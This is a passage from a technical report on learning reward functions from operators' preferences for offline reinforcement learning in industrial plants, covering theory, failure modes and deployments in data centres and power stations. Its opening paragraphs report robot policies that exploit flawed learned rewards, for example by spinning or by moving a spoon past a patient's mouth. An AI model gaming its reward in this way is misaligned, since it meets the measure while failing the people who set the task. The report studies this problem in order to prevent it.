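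The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and spinning took that correlation to an extreme. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's face from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. The reward model therefore learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative behind it, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. A similar mistake seems quite possible on a plant. If the temperature in every logged start-up approaches its target from below, a reward model may learn to reward higher temperatures instead of temperatures closer to the target.

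Tien and colleagues examined several possible causes. One was *distractor features*, which are measurements unrelated to the true reward, such as the angles of the robot's joints. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading measurement was relevant to the true reward. A plant historian contains many measurements, so it's worth asking operators which ones they look at before training a reward model on all of them.

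Noisy answers, which the researchers drew at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, also led to much worse policies, even though fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. Accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal the problem, since it was at least as high as with perfect answers. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that had learned from fewer comparisons.

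The third cause was missing observations. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had data on what happened to the food, and 4.0% when it didn't. In that case the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A policy trained with the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even without those data. A reward model may therefore need measurements that the policy can do without. If operators judge a batch by a laboratory result that isn't in the plant log, engineers should add that result before they fit the reward, even if it arrives too late to guide any action.

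The obvious remedies mostly failed. In the feeding task, a larger neural network matched the true reward more closely on the training data, but less closely in the states that the learned policy visited. Penalizing the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. Fifty rounds of new comparisons that included the latest policy's behaviour also didn't solve the problem. More data did make the learned reward roughly match the true one in a simpler running task, where the true reward depended mainly on forward speed.

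All these policies learned by trial and error in a simulator, so they could move into any states that earned high reward. The results are therefore most relevant to plants that optimise a policy in simulation, and less relevant to offline algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged data.

### Reward confusion in a fixed dataset

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) used fixed datasets to study *reward confusion*, in which a reward model learns to reward something that merely accompanies success. They designed six small grid-world tasks, each with a misleading clue. In three of them, the software-controlled agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Good runs end with the agent standing at the goal, so still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward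 standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has the same position or colour during training but can have any position or colour during testing.

Low-scoring runs made up at most 10% of each dataset, to mimic real records in which expensive failures are rare.

With IMPEC, the proposed remedy, people rank whole runs instead of comparing unrelated pairs. IMPEC selects the run whose position in the ranking should be most informative, and people compare it with runs already in the list until they find its place. That position also implies how the run compares with others in the list, so people don't have to make those comparisons. A complete ranking of 30 plant start-ups with no ties implies 435 pairwise comparisons.

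| Task | Return with standard method | Return with IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Random obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, with a goal that moves | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

These averages come from only five training runs each, and most of the difference between them comes from how often the reward model learned the wrong goal. In a test with 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times (p = 0.082), which is encouraging but not conclusive. Choosing pairs by information gain without ranking them also failed six times, so the ranking seems to matter. With 1,500 comparisons, the standard method's results were about as consistent as IMPEC's with 300.

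Chen and colleagues learned the rewards offline but trained the policies by trial and error, so their failure rates don't measure how often a fully offline method would fail. They also kept the answers fairly free of noise and warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to it. If a tired operator puts one start-up in the wrong place, the software could derive dozens of wrong comparisons from that mistake.

### Asking operators for their reasons

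In the reactor's log, every hour at high feed was also an hour above 180 °C, so a reward model trained on it can't separate the effect of heat on operators' preferences from the effect of high feed. Suppose a better cooling system lets the reactor run at high feed at only 175 °C. High feed is now worth 12, but a reward model that penalises the feed setting still scores it at 7. The policy therefore stays at low feed and gets 2 less reward per hour than it would at high feed.

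An operator could prevent this by adding "because it ran too hot" to a comparison. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, present a method that learns from such reasons. A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and another network turns each segment into a vector φ. The method then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

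$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training makes the part along the reason account for the person's choice. In one version, training also pushes the remainder to contribute equally to both segments' rewards, so that incidental differences can't explain the choice.

The test used simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. A standard reward model for the picking task predicted 98.0% of comparisons correctly with those colours, but only 54.0% after the researchers swapped them. In a version with camera images, accuracy on a pulling task fell from 100% to 5.3%, so the model was almost always choosing by colour. Training one model on four tasks with different colour patterns raised accuracy on the pulling task from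 5.3% to 58.7%, and adding reasons raised it to 98.0%.

Operators might not have to explain every answer. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the method still predicted 78.3% correctly in the picking task after the colour swap. Adding comparisons without reasons helped little, probably because more comparisons can't show whether size or colour matters if the two always go together.

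However, a program supplied all the answers and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct. Operators' reasons will be less reliable. An operator may blame the heat when the real worry was a noisy pump, and the method would then train the reward model on the wrong explanation.

### Why a poor reward does less harm near the log

Offline algorithms that stay close to the log can still work with a poor reward, as the experiments with constant and reversed rewards showed. On the reactor, a policy that rarely leaves low feed will earn about 10 an hour even if its reward model has no temperature penalty.

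However, such a policy can't improve much on the operators, who already earn 9.97 an hour when the best possible policy earns 10. Li and colleagues found something similar with a simulated running robot. Its recorded runs all had the same length, so the data lacked the bias towards good behaviour that early shutdowns create. In most cases, policies trained on wrong rewards at best roughly matched the recorded behaviour.

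More varied data make a better policy possible, but they also make the reward more important. When Li and colleagues used data from several policies, staying within the data was no longer enough for good performance, because the data allowed both good and bad behavior. They conclude that varied data can even be harmful without a good reward. A plant that added unusual periods to its training data could therefore end up with a worse policy unless it also learned more about what its operators wanted.

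Yang, Hu and colleagues got contrasting results from two more of their wrong-reward checks on OPRIDE. When the task was to push a coffee cup, a reward learned from ten comparisons scored 59.4, while zero rewards scored 7.6, random rewards 5.8 and reversed rewards 0.7. But in a football task, reversed rewards scored 44.0, close to the learned reward's 45.4. The researchers attribute the generally large gaps between learned and wrong rewards to their varied data, in which runs by a nearly competent program were rare. They say Li and colleagues' version used only such runs.

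Better predictions of people's choices don't always lead to better offline policies. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of learning a reward from 60 comparisons on 12 simulated tasks. Their method generally predicted new comparisons at least as well as the others, but all five led to policies of similar quality, close to those trained on the true reward. Perhaps all the rewards were good enough, or perhaps the policies' quality depended mostly on the offline data. The wrong-reward check would help distinguish these explanations.

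### When the plant or the operators change

An unchanged policy can also leave the logged region if the plant changes. *Fouling*, the build-up of deposits on equipment, is a common cause. Suppose deposits on the reactor's cooling surfaces raise its temperature at low feed by 1 °C a month. After 11 months, low feed produces 181 °C and is worth 5 an hour instead of 10. The policy still chooses the operators' favourite action, but the log doesn't include low feed at that temperature, or the even lower feed that might now be best.

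Here the dynamics model has become wrong, but a reward that depends on output and temperature would still be right. Engineers could correct the dynamics with new data from normal operation. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach. The method trains a policy on a physics-based model of a reactor, then trains it further on data from the running process if that process differs from the model. The further training might keep up with slow fouling, but each update could also change how the policy acts, which would be a new trial on the plant.

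New feedstock can cause a more sudden shift. In that reactor study, the temperature of the incoming feed varied around 66 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Feedstock arriving at 75 degrees would be outside nearly all of the policy's training data. The reward model might become unreliable as well. *GIFT* (2026), a robotics paper, warns that learned rewards can be unpredictable in states with unfamiliar elements. On a plant, a new impurity might be such an element, especially if operators care about it and the old log never measured it.

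Engineers can prepare for some of these changes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes software trained on many different simulated processes so that it can quickly tune a controller for a new one. This could help with fouling or a replaced valve if the simulations include something similar, but it wouldn't show what operators want under the new conditions.

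After a large change such as the cooling upgrade, engineers might keep the old reward model and train a new policy on it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study *relearning failures*, in which a learned reward fails when it is reused to train a policy from scratch. They point out that much of the earlier work judged rewards only by the performance of policies trained alongside them. Even if the old reward model worked for the first policy, engineers still need to check it before using it to train a second.

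What operators want can change too, even if the equipment stays the same. A rise in energy prices or a serious accident could alter how much output they would give up for a cooler reactor. Suppose the temperature penalty used to be 1 and is now 5, and half of the operators' answers date from each period. Comparing an hour at each feed setting, operators used to prefer high feed 73% of the time and now prefer it 5% of the time. The pooled figure is about 39%, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a penalty of about 2.5. That penalty would still keep the old reactor at low feed, so nobody would notice the mistake. But with the new catalyst, at 14 tonnes an hour, the model would score high feed at 11.5 and choose it, while today's operators would value it at 9 and prefer low feed.

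Recording the date of every answer would let engineers give recent answers more weight. Zhou and Biyik's method could help because it updates the reward model after each answer and can allow for some drift between answers. They suggest this might suit changing conditions, but they designed the method to learn one person's preferences at a time. When they tested it and the four alternatives on answers from a crowd, none predicted the answers well. A control room with four shifts and a changing staff may be more like that crowd than like one person.

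## What do coverage and pessimism guarantee?

Researchers have proved limits on how much a learned policy can lose when it leaves the logged region. Under certain assumptions, a cautious enough algorithm will do nearly as well as any policy the log covers well. A plant manager would want to know which policies those are and whether the assumptions hold on a real plant.

### Measuring coverage

Theorists call the measure of coverage used so far the *concentrability coefficient*. It is a policy's largest *density ratio*, which is the share of time the policy spends on a state and action divided by their share of the log. For a policy that always runs the reactor at high feed, it is 100. The theorems calculate it separately for each step. If d_h^π(s,a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and d_h^μ(s,a) is the same probability for the logged operators,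 then

$$C_{sa}(\pi) = \max_{h}\;\sup_{s,a}\;\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}.$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that the amount of data needed to learn a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to that policy's coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than the logged behaviour. This is a worst-case result, meaning that for any algorithm there is some possible plant on which it would fail. Engineers who know the chemistry can rule out many of those plants, so an untried setting may still be good even if the coefficient is infinite and the log alone can't show that it is.

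Operators compare whole stretches of operation, so the ratio for a whole trajectory matters too. If the reactor's operators chose each hour's feed independently, the chance of three high-feed hours in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. A policy that always uses high feed produces that stretch every time, so the ratio for that stretch is 1,000,000, which is also the importance weight off-policy evaluation would give it. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) point out in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, a ratio of C at each step can become C^H over H steps.

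Real operators don't pick a new feed at random every hour. If the log's 10 high-feed hours were consecutive, 8 of its 998 three-hour stretches would be entirely at high feed, and the ratio would be only about 125. If the high-feed hours were isolated, none of the stretches would be entirely at high feed, and the ratio would be infinite. Engineers should therefore check how long the plant stayed in each mode at a time, as well as the total time it spent there.

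### What caution costs

Suppose three reward models fitted to operators' answers score an hour at high feed at 12, 9 and 7, after deducting 0, 3 and 5 for running hot. All three score low feed at 10. The mean score for high feed is 9.33. Pace and colleagues measure uncertainty by the largest disagreement between any two models, which here is 12 − 7 = 5. An uncertainty penalty with a weight of 1 lowers the score for high feed to 9.33 − 5 = 4.33, so the policy keeps low feed.

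Without the new catalyst, the mean alone would have led to the same choice, but with it pessimism changes the decision. The three scores rise to 14, 11 and 9, with a mean of 11.33, so a policy that used the mean would switch to high feed. The pessimistic score is 6.33, so a pessimistic policy stays at low feed. This is better by 1 an hour if the true penalty is 5, because high feed is then worth 9. If the true penalty is 3, high feed is worth 11, and the pessimistic policy loses 1 an hour for as long as it runs.

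*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same drawback in general terms. A pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if their true value is high. By contrast, software that can experiment usually gives unfamiliar actions high scores, tries them and learns from the results. Without experiments, a score that is too high goes uncorrected until the policy is running on the plant.

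Pessimism works for a fairly simple reason. Suppose the pessimistic score L(π) of every policy is no higher than its true value J(π). The learned policy π̂ is the one with the highest score, so for any other policy π,

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \ge L(\hat{\pi}) \ge L(\pi), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi) - L(\pi).$$

The learned policy π̂ can do worse than π by at most the uncertainty about π. If always running at low feed has a pessimistic score of 9.9, π̂ must earn at least 9.9 an hour, however little anyone knows about high feed. The log only needs to cover one good policy, a condition that researchers call *single-policy coverage*.

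Without pessimism, the log has to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, a condition called *all-policy coverage*. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that their guarantee needs this condition when software fits one reward model, uses it to score the log and passes the result to an offline algorithm. OPRL works in much the same way. Pessimism in the final algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem if it accounts only for uncertainty in the dynamics and treats the learned reward as correct.

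### A guarantee for comparisons

Zhan and colleagues proved the main result for learning from comparisons under single-policy coverage. Their algorithm first finds the reward function that best explains people's answers. It then keeps every reward function that explains them almost as well, and calls this set 𝓡. Finally, it chooses the policy with the best worst case:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\Big(J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big).$$

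The subtracted term is the average reward of some reference trajectories, such as those in the log. Comparisons show only differences in reward, so without this term, subtracting the same amount from every trajectory's reward could make the worst case arbitrarily bad.

If the plant's dynamics are known, then with probability 1 − δ the learned policy's shortfall against any target policy π is at most

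$$J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; C_r(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}.$$

N is the number of comparisons, 𝒩 measures how many candidate reward functions there are, and c is a constant. Because of the square root, halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons.

C_r(π) measures coverage by comparing the error that a wrong reward function could cause in evaluating π with the error that would show up in the comparisons people made. In the worst case it equals the square root of the trajectory ratio, or 1,000 for three hours at high feed. If engineers know that the reward is tonnes minus a fixed penalty for each hot hour, and only the size of the penalty is unknown, C_r falls to about 12, because every comparison between stretches with different numbers of hot hours is then informative about three hot hours in a row. The number of answers needed grows with C_r²,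 so a short list of reward terms, if it is correct, reduces that number by a factor of nearly 7,000.

The factor κ is large when some comparisons are too easy. When one stretch is far better than another, nearly everyone picks it, so the answers contain little information about how much better it is. With the Bradley-Terry formula and rewards that span a range R, κ is e^R + 2 + e^{−R}. On the reactor, κ is about 22 for single hours, where the range is 3, and about 8,100 for three-hour segments, where the range is 9. This increase raises the number of answers the guarantee requires more than 100,000-fold. The bound is a worst case and real learning may be much faster, but it is still a reason to compare short segments of similar quality.

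A plant manager would probably be most reassured by the guarantee that, with high probability, the learned policy is at least as good as the existing operators' average in the log. This holds if the reference trajectories come from the log, because C_r is then zero for the logged behaviour.

That version of the result assumes the dynamics are known. When the software must also learn the dynamics from the log, Zhan and colleagues add a second error term, which depends on how well the log covers the target policy's states and actions. More comparisons would reduce this term only if they came with new plant data.

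### When one answer covers a whole stretch

Zhan and colleagues also prove that good coverage of every step can be useless for learning from comparisons. In a plant version of their example, a procedure requires operators to flush a filter exactly once per shift, in either the first half or the second. For each half, the log then contains some shifts with a flush and some without, so each step looks well covered.

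Suppose the operators gain 1 for each half-shift without a flush under one possible objective, and 1 for each half-shift with a flush under another. Every logged shift has a total of exactly 1 under both objectives, so comparing logged shifts can never show whether flushing is good or bad. The best policy never flushes under the first objective and flushes twice under the second, for a total of 2 in each case. Any policy the software chooses will fall short of that total by at least 1, or half, under one of the objectives. More comparisons from the log wouldn't help, but comparing a logged shift with a simulated shift that has no flush would show which objective is right.

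Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a more encouraging conclusion under stronger assumptions. They assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards, and that the logged operators' choice at each step depends only on the current state. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits a reward for each step to labels given to whole trajectories, and trains a policy pessimistically at the same time. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, its shortfall is

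$$J(\pi^*) - J(\bar{\pi}) = \tilde{O}\!\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}}\right),$$

where n is the number of logged trajectories, π* is the best policy available, π̄ is the learned policy and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The coverage term is the step-by-step ratio, so for three hours at high feed it is 100 instead of a million. Jia and colleagues had already shown that this kind of coverage can be enough, and Ren and Xie found how the error depends on the length of the trajectory.

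Ren and Xie show that with one label per trajectory, the number of trajectories needed grows with H⁴, compared with H³ in the known lower limit when every step has its own reward. For a day of 24 hourly steps, the extra factor of H is 24. It appears even in a case with fully predictable dynamics and good coverage, so it comes purely from combining many rewards into one number. With comparisons between trajectories, the number needed depends on length and coverage in the same way, apart from constants that depend on the Bradley-Terry formula.

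The filter example breaks the assumption about the operators' choices, because whether they flush in the second half depends on what they did in the first. Engineers could repair this by adding "already flushed" to the state, but the log would still contain no second flush, so a policy that flushes twice would have an infinite coefficient.

Ren and Xie's results also assume that rewards add up across steps, but a batch recipe may succeed only if every step is right. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed to learn from such all-or-nothing outcomes can double with each extra step, even with a coefficient of at most 2. For a 20-step recipe, guaranteeing an average loss below 1/8 could take more than 260,000 batches.

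In their worst case, however, the logged policy gets each step right only about half the time, so almost every batch fails. Logs from competent operators will contain many successful batches to learn from. Where failures are common, labels for individual steps would help, though *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that an expert must then judge every step. It also describes a compromise with labels only every few steps. If the log already contains laboratory results from between the stages of a recipe, those might serve as the labels.

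### Why ratings are not rewards

Instead of comparing stretches, an operator could rate each one out of ten. Most offline algorithms could use these ratings as rewards without changes, but Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* that this can fail even with pessimism and good coverage. They study single decisions, in which someone takes one action and gets one reward, a simpler setting than a plant.

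Ji and colleagues assume that people's average ratings rank actions correctly but may distort the distances between them. In their main example, the average rating is the square of the true reward. Actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03 and is harder to detect. Individual ratings can also vary around their averages in complicated ways.

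Under this model, a standard pessimistic algorithm can keep losing a fixed share of the possible reward no matter how many ratings it gets, even though the best action has a coverage ratio of only 2. The algorithm bases its penalty on the variance of the ratings, but human ratings can be extreme more often than that variance suggests. An action with very few ratings may therefore get a high average by luck and still be chosen despite the penalty.

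The algorithm converges if its penalty is set using the exact distribution of the noise, which is rarely known. Even then, the squared ratings slow convergence. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many ratings, compared with four times as many answers for comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

The advantage of comparisons over ratings depends on the assumption that people compare more accurately than they rate, so this result doesn't prove that comparisons are better. When Ji and colleagues gave comparisons the same bias as ratings, the advantage disappeared. In a simple choice between two actions, ratings needed fewer answers unless they were very noisy. Ji and colleagues think the practical success of comparisons supports the assumption, which seems reasonable, but they didn't test it on plant operators.

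Ratings may do more harm over a sequence of decisions. Suppose one two-hour stretch has true hourly rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.8 and 0.1. The first is better, with a total of 1.0 against 0.9. If an operator's hourly ratings are the squares of those rewards, the totals become 0.50 and 0.65, and the software will rank the worse stretch higher. More ratings would only increase its confidence in the wrong ranking. Asking the operator which stretch was better overall avoids this particular mistake.

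### What more answers can and cannot buy

Pace and colleagues prove limits for two ways of choosing comparisons. When operators compare stretches of the log, the learned policy's shortfall against the best policy is at most

$$\underbrace{H R_{\max}\, C_T \sqrt{\frac{c_T\,\ell_T}{N_o}}}_{\text{error from the dynamics}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\alpha\kappa\, C_R \sqrt{\frac{c_R\,\ell_R}{N_p}}}_{\text{error from the reward}}.$$

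N_o is the number of recorded steps in the log, and N_p is the number of answers. C_T and C_R measure how well the log covers the best policy, C_T for learning the dynamics and C_R for learning the reward. R_max is the largest possible reward for a trajectory, c_T and c_R are constants, and ℓ_T and ℓ_R grow slowly with the variety of models considered. α is 1 for randomly chosen pairs and at most 1 for pairs on which the reward models disagree, so choosing pairs by disagreement never worsens the limit but may not improve it.

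With Sim-OPRL, which asks about simulated behaviour, the reward term becomes

$$2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{c_R\,\ell_R}{N_p}}.$$

The guarantee no longer depends on C_R, because the software can simulate the policies it is considering and doesn't need similar ones in the log. The term for the dynamics is unchanged. Asking operators about a simulated shift at high feed can show how much they dislike heat, but not how hot the reactor would really get.

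Let ε_T be the error that remains because of the dynamics. Guaranteeing a total error of ε takes a number of answers that grows roughly as 1/(ε − ε_T)². Suppose ε_T is 0.5 because there are few data at high feed. Guaranteeing a total error of 0.6 then takes 25 times as many answers as guaranteeing 1.0, and no number of answers will guarantee 0.5. If better plant data cut ε_T to 0.2, guaranteeing 0.6 would take a sixteenth as many answers.

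Pace and colleagues show that ε_T isn't a strict floor, because errors in the reward and the dynamics can cancel. In their example, caution about the dynamics alone leads the software to choose the worse of two actions. Adding caution about the reward makes the two actions tie, so the software may choose the better one, but only by chance, which a plant can't rely on.

More of the same log may not help either. Another 1,000 hours at low feed would double the reactor's log, but it would also halve high feed's share and raise its ratio from 100 to 200. Ren and Xie's limit depends on the ratio divided by the amount of data, so it wouldn't change. Ten more hours at high feed would help far more. Engineers might find some in older archives, but otherwise they would need a new trial on the plant.

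### Do the assumptions hold on a plant?

The theorems assume that the true reward is among the software's candidates. If operators care about a noisy pump and the pump's noise isn't in the log, no candidate can include it. Pessimism doesn't protect against this, because the candidates may all give the same scores. Three reward models that all left out the temperature penalty would each score high feed at 12, and a penalty based on the differences between their scores would be zero.

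The true dynamics must be among the candidates too, and must stay the same across the log. Fouling, new valves and changes of feedstock break the second assumption to some degree. Using only recent records would help, but the log would be shorter and contain fewer unusual hours.

Large plants also fall outside the cases that theorists understand best. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, concentrate on problems with a finite number of states and actions, and acknowledge that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings. When measurements are continuous, software has to generalise between states, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that standard coverage is then not enough, even if the candidate value functions include the correct one. Ren and Xie also have to assume that the candidates include, at least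 approximately, the result of every planning step the algorithm might take.

Pessimism also relies on *calibrated* uncertainty, meaning penalties large enough to cover the models' real errors. Otherwise L(π) may exceed J(π), and the argument for pessimism fails. Zhan and colleagues' method guarantees calibration in theory, but *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls the method not implementable because it requires exact sets of plausible rewards and dynamics, and then a plan for the worst case across them. Zhan and colleagues accept that the planning step is hard in general and suggest an approximation. Pace and colleagues instead use the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks, with penalty weights that users must choose.

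An ensemble can be overconfident because models trained on the same few high-feed hours may share the same error. Engineers could test for this by leaving an unusual period out of the training data and checking how often the temperatures recorded then fall within the ensemble's range. Failing this test would be a clear warning, but passing it would be less conclusive because the learned policy may take the plant into conditions even more unusual than that period.

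The Bradley-Terry formula allows for random errors, but not for a mistake shared by the whole crew. Since people judge a stretch of operation partly by how it ends, their preferences may not reflect a sum of hourly rewards. Zhan and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the whole trajectory, but then the log may need to cover whole trajectories. Ren and Xie avoid this requirement by assuming that the hourly rewards add up. An engineer has to decide which assumption is closer to how the operators think.

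The assumption that the log covers a good policy is probably the easiest for a well-run plant to satisfy. Skilled operators produced the log, so their usual way of running the plant is both good and well covered. However, a policy that performs only as well as they do isn't much of an improvement.

A learned policy can gain more from differences between crews. Suppose the day crew handles start-ups better, the night crew handles alarms better, and both crews often face the same situations. If each crew supplied half the records, a policy that combined their strengths would have a coverage coefficient of about 2. It could outperform both crews using only actions that the log covers well, but there would be no guarantee for an action that neither crew had taken.

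## How have these methods fared on plants and plant simulators?

Several teams have trained policies on logs and then used them on real equipment. In the best-documented cases, researchers wrote the reward by hand, sometimes with advice from engineers. Those cases are evidence about distribution shift, because the policies' actions differed from those in the log, but not about learning what operators want.

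In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to control the cooling of two server rooms in a Chinese data centre. The system in *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) advised operators at four coal-fired power stations in China. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) ran a policy on DIII-D, an experimental fusion machine in San Diego.

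Other studies did not use live equipment. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) used two simulated plants. The reactor study by Chan and colleagues is a follow-up to it. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (Wu, Cao and Cao, 2025) replayed logged batches from a cigarette factory.

| Study | Source of the reward | Place of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dow production planning | Learned from planners' past plans | Held-out plans and an expert interview |
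| Lake Como dam | Learned from the operator's past releases | Historical records |
| Inverse reinforcement learning on reactors | Learned from automatic controllers or trained software | Simulator |
| Preference-based predictive control | Learned from comparisons made by a formula | Simulator |
| Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz | Written by hand | Simulator |
| Chan and colleagues | Written by hand | Simulator |
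| Wu and colleagues | Written by hand | Log, using the controller's own predictions |
| Sonker and colleagues | Written by hand | Learned models, then the running machine |
| Zhan, Xu and colleagues | Written by hand, with some weights from experts | Running power stations |
| Zhan, Zhu and colleagues | Written by hand, with advice from site engineers | Running data centre and a small testbed |

None of the rewards that came from people were used on a running plant. There are also no live results from refineries or steelworks, only from power stations, a data centre and a fusion machine.

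### Cooling a data centre

The data-centre study is the strongest live test. Each of the two server rooms has 10 or 11 cooling units, which blow air over pipes of chilled water and into the aisles between the servers. Every five minutes, the policy chose a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit it controlled. It had learned from about 320,000 records, covering 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. The records came from conventional automatic controllers, so they covered a narrow range of actions.

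The reward was

$$r = r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\big(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\big) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\big(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\big).$$

Here f_m and o_m are the fan speed and valve opening of unit m, L_m is the temperature of the air leaving it, and T_n is the temperature at sensor n in the cold aisles. The constant r₀ keeps the reward positive. Fan power grows with the cube of speed, so a fan running 10% slower uses about 27% less power. Each logarithm is close to zero when the temperature is well below its limit, ρ, and grows by about 1 for each degree above that limit.

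Zhan, Zhu and colleagues set the weights β so that each term had a similar average size in the log. This is convenient, but it doesn't measure how much extra energy anyone would use to avoid an extra degree. The exact weights may not have mattered much, since making the penalty for letting the cold aisle get warm five or ten times larger left energy use on the testbed about the same.

Training used two penalties to keep the policy close to the logged data. The first penalised the squared difference between the policy's actions and the logged ones. The second used a dynamics model that predicts changes both forwards and backwards in time. The two predictions should cancel out, so training penalised actions for which they didn't.

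Before deployment, the researchers evaluated candidate policies offline and inspected the actions the policies proposed. The data centre's operator then let them control only four units per room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. Once the results looked good, the operator let them control six units, and later all of them. The software also averaged each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes.

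The table shows the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers.

| Room | Conventional control | Policy on 4 units | Policy on 6 units | Policy on all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.32–4.42% | 3.62–3.68% | 3.63% | 3.40% |
| B | 6.03–6.04% | 5.16–5.19% | 5.06% | 4.85% |

These are improvements of 14% to 21%, which save about 1 kilowatt-hour for every 100 that the servers use. That figure excludes the chillers that supply the cold water, although the water's temperature and the pump frequency stayed stable when the policy took over. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 without breaking a temperature limit.

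The comparisons were not randomised. The conventional figures in the table come from two days in May, and the figures for full control come from October and November. In a longer comparison in room B, the policy controlled four units for a fortnight, followed by a fortnight of conventional control. Energy use was lower under the policy at every level of server load, so a lucky choice of days is less likely to explain the whole saving.

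On the testbed, which had 22 servers and one cooling unit, two competing methods used little energy but let the cold aisle exceed its temperature limit. One of them was conservative Q-learning, a popular offline algorithm. It gives low value estimates to unfamiliar actions, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that temperatures stay within limits.

Other cooling projects make the size of these savings plausible. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers at DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two live sites. The better-known figure of a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy is less certain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to that result's lack of reproducibility. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center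 cooling optimization* (2024) describes training on historical data and on simulated conditions the buildings had not yet experienced, to avoid the risk of overheating real servers.

### Advising power-station operators

*DeepThermal* is older, but it is more relevant to the control rooms this report covers because people made the decisions in its data. Operators at a coal-fired station adjust the coal, air and water so the fuel burns completely. Zhan, Xu and colleagues trained their software on one to two years of records from each station. They left out older data because worn or replaced equipment might have made it misleading.

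Their reward weighted combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. Experts chose the weights on violations of safety limits. The researchers justified the 0.8 by saying that efficiency is many power stations' main concern. That may well be true, but they didn't infer it from the operators' actions.

The policy learned partly from real records and partly from a simulator trained on them. Two filters limited the effect of simulator errors. The first discarded a simulated step if small random changes to its inputs greatly changed the prediction. The second reduced the reward for steps that looked unlike those in the log.

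A control-room screen showed each current setting with the recommended one below it, and used colours to mark large differences. Operators made the changes themselves. In six tests of about one to two hours each at two stations, efficiency rose by at most 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. That is a useful amount if it lasts, since half a point at a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

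However, those figures are the largest increases over the starting value, and the tests had no simultaneous comparison. Efficiency readings fluctuate, so the highest reading in an hour will usually be above the first one even if nobody changes anything. Other measurements make a real improvement more likely. In one test, for example, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But a two-hour test can't show whether the new settings cause deposits or wear over several months.

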